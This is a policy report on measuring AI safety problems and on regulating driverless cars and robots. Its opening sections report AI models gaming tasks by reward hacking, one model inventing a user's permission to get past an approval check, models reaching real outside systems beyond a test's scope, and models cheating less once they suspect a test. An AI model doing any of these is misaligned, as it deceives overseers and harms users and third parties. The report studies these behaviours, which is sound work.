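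All these figures describe one model, so whether it complied with a law capping reward hacking at 1% would depend on what the regulator counted. The lowest figure comes closest to ordinary work, which is reassuring, but it covers only what monitoring caught during internal use at Anthropic, not use by customers. There has also been progress since earlier Claude models, which cheated successfully in between 0.12% and 0.44% of training episodes on a large family of coding tasks.

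The login result is an example of reward hacking, a problem that Concrete Problems in AI Safety described in 2016. Some training tasks presented a login screen but gave the model no password, so a model that guessed "admin" could finish the task and earn the reward. The habit then spread to other tasks. When Anthropic audited its computer-use tasks, it found that about half either rewarded hacking or made it possible, and it withdrew those tasks until it could improve them. An earlier check had missed some of the hacks because it used older models that were not capable enough to find them, and any fixed test cited in a law would become outdated in the same way as models improved.

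On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0% for two Claude models from 2025 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These results suggest that developers could meet a strict legal limit on exploit rates in this kind of test.

Telling a model not to cheat helps, but not reliably. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model hacked 37.5% of coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly when given no instruction against it, and 20.0% when told not to. On impossible computer-use tasks, the older Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%), though the difference may be chance. In the experiments in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), written prohibitions delayed and reduced reward hacking during training but did not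 prevent it, and the models' written reasoning often disguised it. A manufacturer that puts such a rule in its robot's instructions still has to check what the robot does.

### Side effects in current models

Side effects are harder to count because someone must first define damage. Anthropic has done so for one kind of case, in which an agent destroys things while carrying out a user's task. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same online summary, Claude Opus 4.5 failed the test 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 failed 8.2% and Mythos Preview 0.8%. Opus 4.5 is also one of the two models that scored 0% on the Reward Hacking Benchmark, so a clean result on one of the five problems seems to be weak evidence about another.

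The remaining failures can be strange. In one case in the September report, a safety check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, a deletion that would free computing power. To get that computing power, Fable 5.1 made up a quotation in which the user gave permission.

The worst recent cases happened during testing. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This is close to what the 2016 paper meant by side effects, which is damage to things outside the task while doing the task.

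Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more incidents, in which Claude was told during an outside partner's tests that it was in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from its security tests, other evaluations and training, and found no other case as serious. Such failures were extremely rare in that collection, but Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of the institute's runs, so an average over many kinds of task would hide a high failure rate in a few of them.

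### Which of the five a law could cite

Of the 2016 paper's problems, reward hacking comes closest to having a test that a statute or regulation could name. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) consists of 89 coding tasks with planted loopholes, and software automatically detects whether an agent exploits them, so no one has to judge the result. It implements the trip wire proposed in the 2016 paper. The tasks are public, so a regulator could run them without relying on the agent's developer. The test lacks only a pass mark, which a legislature or regulator would have to choose.

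The warning about agents that see through trip wires is coming true as well. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two days later, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported a small and tentative experiment on a task with a planted loophole. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% with an added line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

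cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes a related figure from the company's report on Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, signs that the model took the situation for a test were linked to a choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how far this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If models behave better when they notice a test, a legal pass mark would certify their conduct in tests. A regulator would then need unannounced checks or records from real use too.

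A law could cite a test for specific harmful side effects, such as deleting files without permission, but not yet one for unwanted change in general, because there is no agreed measure of change.

Distributional shift is in a similar position. Three of the four language models tested in its gridworld scored between −34 and −55, and the best averaged −6.54, out of a possible 40 or so. But the game tests only one known change to a small grid. A regulator can list conditions that a robot must handle, such as wet floors or poor light, and test each one, but the original problem was about conditions that nobody had listed.

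Safe exploration also has a gridworld, an island surrounded by water, and all four models came close to a perfect score on it. But they were not learning as they played, so the result shows little about the danger of learning by trial and error. The law deals with this problem more simply, by restricting where and how a machine may experiment. California, for example, requires autonomous vehicles to complete test miles with a safety driver before test miles without one.

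Scalable oversight has no test that a law could cite. A test needs known correct answers, and scalable oversight concerns tasks for which those are impractical to produce. Researchers can simulate such tasks by hiding answers they already have, but a good result wouldn't show whether the method works when nobody has the answers.

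## Engineering standards for driverless cars and robots

The technical standards that carmakers and robot manufacturers use are much more specific than a research agenda like *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. An engineer can learn from them which faults to look for, what evidence to keep and how to limit the force of a robot's arm. But meeting any one standard does not establish that a driverless car or a robot is safe, because each covers only one source of danger or one part of the evidence. Most also leave the manufacturer to decide how much risk is acceptable.

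### Five standards for one driverless car

Suppose a driverless car hits a pedestrian at dusk. Engineers have a different standard for each of four possible causes. A camera cable may have broken, or low sun may have dazzled a working camera. The pedestrian may have been in a wheelchair, and wheelchairs may have been rare in the data used to train the car's neural network. Or the car may have detected her and wrongly assumed that she would stay on the kerb.

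ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers hazards caused by faults such as a broken cable or faulty software. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. Hazards with worse ratings require more rigorous design and testing.

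The last of those ratings depends on avoiding harm "through the timely reactions of the driver", and a driverless taxi has no driver. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose supplementing the standard with two measures: how reliably the car can switch to a backup system and reach a safe state in time, and how well people nearby can predict what the car will do. They would also compare how the backup is designed to perform with how it performs in a particular place, since a car designed to pull onto the shoulder can't do so when the shoulder is blocked. Three of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. For now, manufacturers that apply ISO 26262 to driverless cars have to reinterpret one of its three ratings, and they may do so in different ways.

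ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a dazzled camera. An early draft of the standard sorted driving situations into four groups by whether they were safe and whether the engineers knew about them. The team tries to fix the unsafe situations it knows about and to discover as many new ones as it can for a given effort. How long to keep looking is a matter of judgement. The work also requires a description of how the car should behave, but *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that ISO 21448 gives no guidance on writing one.

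ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components, including the data that developers use to train and test them. For example, a developer following it should ask whether the training data contained enough wheelchairs. The document doesn't set one error rate that every pedestrian detector must meet. ISO sells it as a "publicly available specification" (PAS), a type of document that ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard requires.

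For a set of common driving situations, IEEE 2846, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), lists what a developer must consider about the movements of other road users, such as how fast a pedestrian might go. It does not cover errors of perception or prediction, and the IEEE working group warns on its page that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios.

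UL 4600 lists the topics that a safety case for an autonomous product must address, and a company can use the results of its ISO work as evidence in that case. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, 2026) combines it with ISO 5083, which covers the design and testing of automated driving systems. But according to UL's *Intent and key principles*, UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Its scope clause, in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

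A company could therefore follow all five standards carefully and still have no agreed answer to whether its car is safe enough to carry passengers. IEEE (2022) wrote in slides about its own standard that following the other main standards "only ensures an AV built to best practices", not necessarily one with an acceptable risk.

### Mobileye's formula for a safe gap

Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed the most precise rule available, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in 2017. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It expresses this duty in RSS as five common-sense rules, including not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, and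 then defines them mathematically.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues for a rule that engineers can prove a car follows, on the grounds that test driving could never supply enough evidence. To show that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planning software.

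The rule against hitting someone from behind requires a minimum gap to the car ahead:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The symbols are:

- d: the minimum gap, from the front of the following car to the back of the car ahead, in metres
- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the following (rear) car and the car ahead (front), in metres per second
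- ρ: the following car's response time, in seconds
- a: the most the following car might accelerate during that time, in m/s²
- b_min: the least braking the following car will then apply, in m/s²
- b_max: the hardest braking it expects from the car ahead, in m/s²

The formula describes a situation in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can just as the follower is speeding up. The first two terms are the distance the follower travels before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the car ahead travels while stopping.

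Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Before reacting, the follower covers 10.4 metres and speeds up to 21.5 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 21.5²/8 = 57.8 metres to stop. The car ahead stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. If the follower can count on braking at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 38.5 metres and the minimum gap to about 24 metres.

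The choice also affects how many cars a road can carry. The figures in the last column below are for a road where every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the minimum gap.

| Follower's braking (b_min) | Braking expected ahead (b_max) | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m | about 1,500 |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 24 m | about 2,500 |
| 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 29 m | about 2,100 |

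Once the values are fixed, an inspector with the car's records can calculate the required gap and check whether the car kept it. No other guideline or law discussed so far allows such an exact check of how a machine moves. Engineers can also run the check while the car is driving. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which complex software normally drives and a monitor watches the gap. If the gap becomes too short, a simpler controller takes over and brakes, and the main software resumes once the gap is comfortably long again.

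However, arithmetic can't determine whether 43 metres or 24 is the right gap. The brakes limit b_min, but somebody has to decide whether to plan for new tyres on a dry road or worn ones in the rain. Raising b_max protects against more drivers who brake hard, but it slows traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider the extreme case of an infinite b_max, in which a car must treat every moving car ahead as if it were standing still. That would add 25 metres to both gaps.

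Mobileye concluded that the parameters of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) should be "determined to some reasonable values by regulation", even though it had strong commercial reasons to want a rule it could apply by itself. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) gives a reason for governments to set these values. RSS permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving, and the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts.

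### The missing numbers in IEEE 2846

IEEE 2846 does not set these values. When a car follows another vehicle, its developer must assume that the vehicle ahead may brake at up to β_max, which is the same quantity as b_max in Mobileye's formula. IEEE's slides from shortly before the standard's final approval give only the symbol, without a number. They also give only symbols for a pedestrian's speed and a cyclist's sideways movement.

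The standard covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. That definition still leaves a wide range. The working group's literature review on pedestrians found a maximum walking speed of 1.8 m/s in one study and a running speed of 12.4 m/s in others, about Usain Bolt's top speed. A car would have to drive very slowly through town to allow for every pedestrian running that fast, but it will sometimes hit a runner if it allows only for walking.

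IEEE 3321-2024, a recommended practice, describes ways to identify and validate the values. IEEE has also amended the main standard to cover lane changes and more types of road user. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives bounds for four situations from recorded traffic. Such data can show how rarely drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², but cannot determine what frequency is acceptably low.

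Regulators had supplied very few of the numbers by January 2022, when IEEE's slides cited only two precedents. German rules allowed an automated car to assume that vehicles ahead would brake at no more than 10 m/s². A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treated any braking demand above 5 m/s² by the automated car as an emergency manoeuvre.

Leaving the values open can cause a crash between two cars that both follow the standard. Suppose one company assumes that cars ahead brake at no more than 8 m/s², so its car follows at 24 metres in the example above. The car in front, made by another company, can brake at 10 m/s². If it brakes fully at the worst moment, the follower hits it at about 28 km/h. Neither company has miscalculated or used a value that IEEE 2846 prohibits.

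*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing every car against a common reference would not necessarily solve this problem. Its first example uses points on a plane, where two points are safe together if they are within a fixed distance of each other, say 10 metres. One company's point can be 10 metres west of the reference point and another's 10 metres east. Both pass the test, but they are 20 metres apart, so they are not safe together.

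A stricter test is needed to prevent this. It should pass a car only if the car is safe alongside any group of cars that could safely share the road with the reference. With one reference, only an exact copy passes. Adding references lets more designs pass, because each one reduces the variety of unfamiliar cars that a new car might meet. Li and colleagues give the job of publishing the references to a regulator, because developers keep their designs secret from one another, which makes the job hard for even careful companies to do alone.

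### Objections to Mobileye's formula

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) confirmed the formula for common situations but found that it can miss a collision that happens while both cars are still braking, because it compares only where they come to rest. Suppose the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the car ahead at only 4, with the other values as before. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero, but the follower needs about 2.4 metres because it reacts late and is briefly the faster car. The original proof had assumed that the car ahead brakes harder, so Koopman and colleagues added a correction for when the follower does. Intel, which owned Mobileye, paid for the work and employed a co-author, but anyone can repeat the calculation. Outsiders could not have found and repaired such an error in a rule that only required drivers to keep a reasonable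 distance.

Getting the accurate measurements the formula needs is a harder problem. Sensors can mismeasure a speed or a gap, and Koopman and colleagues note that a run of bad readings always has some probability, however small. The car's estimate of its own braking may also be wrong. If it keeps a 24-metre gap based on braking at 6 m/s², but a puddle has soaked its brakes and it can manage only 4 m/s², it could hit the car ahead at about 45 km/h.

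Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed handling sensing errors separately, with at least two independent systems able to detect any object. They calculated that validating the sensors this way would take around 100,000 hours of driving data instead of a billion. This reduction depends on the systems failing independently, but heavy rain might cause them to fail together.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a version of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) that accounts for uncertain perception. Testers compare the manoeuvres that the car classifies as safe with those that a reference system classifies as safe, and any that only the car classifies as safe may be dangerous. The method can also convert the car's confidence in its perception into a minimum probability that a manoeuvre is safe. This is more realistic than a guarantee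 that ignores bad sensors, but a regulator or company must still decide what probability is high enough.

RSS can also make a car too cautious. Koopman and colleagues calculated gaps for two cars travelling at 90 km/h. The gap was 727 metres when the follower was on ice and the car ahead had excellent grip, but a few dozen metres when both had good grip. A car that always kept the icy-road distance would be safe, but other drivers would not put up with it on a warm summer day.

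Their remedy is to divide a car's operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, such as a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph. Engineers can then prove that the gap chosen for each set is suitable. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly recognised which conditions it is in. Mobileye's follow-up, *Vision Zero* (2019), argues that RSS can eliminate accidents without reducing traffic flow if everybody complies. The table above suggests that the effect on flow depends heavily on the parameters.

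A more basic criticism is that RSS equates safety with not being at fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aimed for a car that never causes an accident, but a car that stops correctly can still be struck from behind. Its passengers may be hurt even though it complied with RSS. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) uses the rules to assign responsibility for accidents, but calls it unrealistic to assume that all drivers will follow them exactly.

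Mobileye answers that nobody can promise more. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot prevent one of them from swerving into it. RSS also requires a car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another, even if someone else is at fault. This requirement is a good answer to the charge that RSS permits a car to crash as long as it is in the right. But the number of RSS violations still doesn't measure safety, so a regulator that wants to reduce injuries has to count them.

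### Standards for robots and humanoids

The main robot standards deal mostly with physical hazards. ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots in two parts, one for the robot and one for the installation around it. ISO 13482:2014 covers personal care robots. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, write that these standards address matters such as collision forces, emergency stops and limits on where a robot may move.

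Software can check some of these requirements while a robot works. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes how researchers monitored the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker in a simulated warehouse, using limits derived from standards for collaborative robots. But simulation can miss problems that appear in physical hardware, as another team in the report found when testing a robotic arm for catching space debris.

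Physical limits do not settle what a robot ought to do. Eide and Holt give the example of a care-home resident who says "Give me my insulin." A robot could hand over the syringe gently, without entering a forbidden area, and still endanger her. They think it should refuse and call a nurse. Their company, Wybe Labs, promotes its own certification scheme for this kind of judgement, so it benefits if customers believe that existing standards fall short. But Perlo, Robey and colleagues, who are mostly academic and policy researchers, also find in *Embodied AI* (2025) that current rules for robots are poorly suited to machines that act with great autonomy and keep learning.

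Under Wybe Labs' scheme, a robot must complete at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours (one in 400 hours), before it can work with limited supervision in a place such as a care home. An inspector could check this as easily as the 24-metre gap, but Eide and Holt acknowledge that the figures are proposals that have not been empirically validated. A care home that adopted them would be accepting a private company's view of how often a robot may need human intervention.

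Humanoids create a physical problem that older standards did not have to cover. Cutting the power to an arm bolted to a factory floor usually makes it safer, but a robot that balances actively may fall over, perhaps onto the person who pressed the emergency button. ISO is preparing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, but Eide and Holt still list it as a committee draft in September 2026. They also report that 1X Technologies is already shipping NEO, a two-legged robot for the home, and that Agility Robotics' Digit robots are working in warehouses. Until ISO finishes the standard, buyers can't ask the maker of a humanoid to show that it meets a dedicated international standard.

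### Who checks compliance, and who can read the rules

The bodies that write these standards leave it to others to check whether machines meet them. Li and colleagues point out that IEEE 2846 has no procedure for assessing conformity. The IEEE slides suggest methods a developer could use, including simulation, track tests and mathematical proof, but do not define what counts as a pass.

UL 4600 goes further and requires both a self-assessment and an independent one, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The independent assessor can still work for the company being assessed. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, written by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and whether its claims can be traced to evidence.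 The assessor then reports how far the company has met the standard, but the company doesn't have to show the safety case to anyone outside.

An assessor inside the company may understand the car better than an outside one, and confidentiality probably makes engineers more willing to write down what worries them. But a passenger has to trust the company's account of its own work. The assessment can also become outdated, since a single software update can change two million vehicles overnight, as Li and colleagues note.

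A company that departs from one of these standards can no longer honestly claim to conform to it, but any further penalty has to come from outside the standard. California's permit rules let officials request evidence a company could keep private under UL 4600. The United Nations regulation of 2026 uses safety cases too.

Most of the texts also cost money, although whether the public must have free access to standards with legal effect is unsettled in Europe. IEEE 2846, a 59-page standard on assumptions, costs €73.87 as a PDF. A printed copy of the second edition of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), was listed at €847.74 before tax, though UL lets people read the standard online for free if they register. Carmakers can easily afford these prices. A cyclist who wants to know how far a driverless car should have expected her to swerve would have to buy IEEE 2846, which gives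 a symbol for that distance instead of a number.

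## Voluntary guidance for driverless cars in the United States

Engineering standards leave others to decide how safe a driverless car must be, and the US federal government has not decided. Since 2016 its road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has mostly published guidance on automated driving. But NHTSA can also act against unsafe vehicles and demand crash reports, and states such as California can withhold permits. Because guidance has always operated alongside these binding powers, judging its effect requires looking at who acted in each case and under what power.

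### Federal guidance since 2016

NHTSA's first policy on automated vehicles, in September 2016, included a plan for voluntary safety self-assessments but raised the possibility of making them compulsory later. A second policy in September 2017 listed 12 subjects for the assessments, such as cybersecurity and how a car detects and responds to objects. It gave developers little detail on how to achieve safety in any of these areas and no way to tell whether they had succeeded. A third policy in October 2018 kept this approach.

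This history comes from a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on a fatal crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them.

Some of the advice was too loose for compliance to be checked. NHTSA encouraged companies to consider whether it was "reasonable and appropriate" to monitor a human driver's attention, so a company that considered monitoring and decided against it had still followed the guidance.

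NHTSA's binding powers are older and broader. It can act against a safety defect even when the vehicle meets every federal standard, usually through a recall. Since 2021, its Standing General Order has also required named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency had previously learned of such crashes haphazardly, from the news, police or companies that chose to report them. NHTSA narrowed the order in 2025, but companies must still report most of the crashes it originally covered.

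### Why federal standards must be objective

The United States uses self-certification for vehicles. NHTSA writes the performance requirements, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets them, and the agency checks afterwards. In many other countries, a government authority must approve a vehicle's design before anyone can sell it.

This system works only if the requirements are objective. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told Bloomberg in an interview republished by Claims Journal that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". A maximum stopping distance from a given speed is objective because the company and the agency can both measure it and get the same answer, whereas they could disagree about whether a vehicle drives carefully near roadworks.

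California can use a standard as vague as "unreasonable risk" because an official applies it before granting a permit. Under self-certification, the manufacturer would apply it to its own cars. Even Mobileye's formula for a safe gap could not become a federal standard until NHTSA chose the braking figures to use in it.

NHTSA has no standard for how an automated system drives, so a car can meet every federal requirement and still drive badly, as one did in 2018.

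### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
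| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and assumed that she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, soon predicting that it would stay in the next lane |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the SUV's lane, and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was imminent, and suppressed braking for one second |
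| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The system detected the woman early enough but never determined what she was doing. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The system also discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, so each change erased its record of her walking towards the car's lane.

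By a rough calculation, this wasted 3.5 seconds. At about 20 m/s (45 mph), and with Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the car could brake, it needed about 42 metres to stop. It therefore had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, and it had first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

Uber deliberately included the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the pause began. If the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, the system also did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

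Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have helped, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's later simulations, which assumed perfectly working sensors, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Switching the system off did not violate any federal standard, because none required cars to have automatic emergency braking.

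That left the operator as the main safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that the pedestrian had crossed illegally, possibly because methamphetamine had affected her judgement, and that Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

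But Uber had made operator distraction more likely and more dangerous. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. Their reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the crash. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

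By the time of the crash, SAE's advice on operator training and oversight for prototype testing had been available since March 2015, and NHTSA's guidance on 12 subjects had been public for six months. Uber submitted a safety self-assessment in November 2018, more than seven months after the crash.

Uber then acted without a specific order. It halted testing in every city the day after the crash, a week before Arizona's governor suspended its testing there. By the time it resumed testing that December, it had put a second person back in each car, created a separate safety department, stopped suppressing emergency braking, and changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's system could stay on. These were serious improvements, but they also show that the known conflict between the two braking systems could be solved, and that Uber solved it only after somebody had died.

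The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require anyone testing on public roads to submit a self-assessment, and that it evaluate whether each company's safeguards were adequate. NHTSA still treats the self-assessments as voluntary.

### What Cruise left out of its crash reports

When a Cruise robotaxi injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, officials had more power to act, and they used it. Another vehicle had thrown the woman into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

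Cruise, which General Motors controlled, had to report the crash to NHTSA within a day and again within ten days. Neither report mentioned the dragging, according to Products Liability Law Reporter. Cruise disclosed it in an updated report the following month. CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty* reports that Cruise did not share the crucial footage with California regulators and that the original video segment ended when the car first stopped.

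Three authorities penalised Cruise:

| Authority | Power | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Permit for driverless cars | Withdrew Cruise's licence |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Regulation of passenger services | Fined Cruise $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Standing General Order on crash reports | $1.5 million penalty, a corrective action plan and two years of extra reporting |

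The DMV's decision mattered most. After it, Cruise suspended driverless operations across the country (Fortune, 2024). A month after the crash, the company recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. The two fines (SFist, 2024) came the next year and were small for a company backed by General Motors.

NHTSA penalized Cruise for submitting incomplete crash reports, not for dragging a pedestrian. No federal standard required a driverless car to check for someone underneath before it moved off. Without the reporting order, Cruise's account of the crash to NHTSA would have been voluntary, and leaving out the dragging would have breached no reporting duty. Cruise left it out at first despite the order, but the order gave NHTSA grounds to penalize the omission.

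### Waymo's crash rates

The best evidence for a permissive approach is that Waymo, which has operated without any federal standard for driving behaviour, seems to crash much less than people do. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares the company's crash rates in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025.

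Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In a later update covering 127 million miles to September 2025, the company reported 91% fewer serious crashes. Differences this large are unlikely to come from luck or small errors in the comparison.

The comparison group still matters. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment, so a sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. A good record on surface streets is also little guide to performance on freeways, where Waymo had trouble with construction zones in 2026. And the U.S. road death rate is a little over one per 100 million miles, so neither total is large enough to compare deaths reliably.

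Waymo employees did the research, and the company supplied the mileage figures. The crash counts are more reliable because Waymo has to report crashes to NHTSA under the Standing General Order. The strongest case for light regulation therefore depends partly on data that a binding rule requires.

Statistics about Tesla's driver-assistance system illustrate the risk of looser comparisons. According to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data* (2026), researchers told Reuters that Tesla had compared its crashes in which airbags deployed with a national rate that included much milder crashes. It also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older. Two senators asked NHTSA whether it had ever evaluated the claims or requested the underlying data. Kusano and colleagues avoided the first error by comparing crashes of similar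 severity.

Waymo's record shows that a capable company can drive safely under the American system, but not that federal guidance was the reason, since Uber had the same guidance in 2018. California's permit rules, the threat of recalls and the need to attract passengers also encouraged Waymo to drive safely.

### Recalls for bad driving

NHTSA has used its power over defects to address driving behaviour that its standards don't cover. In 2026, Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles over freeway construction zones, according to the Bloomberg article in Claims Journal. The company had announced another recall in December 2025 because its cars drove past stopped school buses, and it was still facing scrutiny over the problem in July 2026.

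American drivers learn to stop for a school bus before they get a licence. A test could check whether a driverless car stops for one, but federal law does not require such a test before the car goes into service. A recall comes after the cars have failed, and the repair may not work, as Waymo's repeat incursion in November showed.

In July, the government also asked developers to stop their cars from getting in the way of police, fire trucks and ambulances. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the Department of Transportation's warning that a car unable to deal safely with emergency crews "is a danger to the general public". Morrison planned to discuss this with companies in the following weeks.

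This appeal was not binding, but a company that ignored it would risk a defect investigation. California's two-minute deadline for directing a fleet out of an emergency zone is clearer, because both sides can tell whether the company has met it.

### Cars without pedals

Federal standards regulate equipment much more strictly than driving, because the government wrote them for cars with human drivers. Companies that want to sell a car without a brake pedal or mirrors have had to find a way around the standards.

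In July 2026, NHTSA approved an exemption that Amazon's Zoox had requested, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026). Tesla instead certified the Cybercab itself. On September 3, it put a small number of the cars, which have no conventional pedals, steering wheels or mirrors, into commercial service in Austin and told NHTSA that they met all applicable standards.

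The difficulty is deciding which standards are "applicable". NHTSA opened an investigation the same day to examine the process and data behind Tesla's certification, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). One question is how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply to the car. The investigation concerns whether the cars were legal to put on the road, not how well they drive, and covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

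Zoox's route gives the government more control. To grant an exemption for commercial use, NHTSA must invite public comment and find that the exemption is in the public interest. Since June 2025 it has also been able to attach an "operational authorization", which sets conditions on how the exempted vehicles operate. These conditions can change as the technology develops. For example, a company might start with a low-speed service in a small area and need permission to expand.

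A company needs this review, which resembles a permit to drive, only if its car lacks required equipment. A driverless car with an ordinary brake pedal and mirrors could avoid the review even if its software were equally poor.

NHTSA is now removing many of the equipment rules. In June 2026 it proposed to drop the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake control in vehicles built only for automated driving. The proposal would keep the rules on stopping distance (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*). It is sensible, since a pedal doesn't make passengers safer if the car isn't designed to let anyone use it. The existing standards stay in force until NHTSA finishes rewriting them, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

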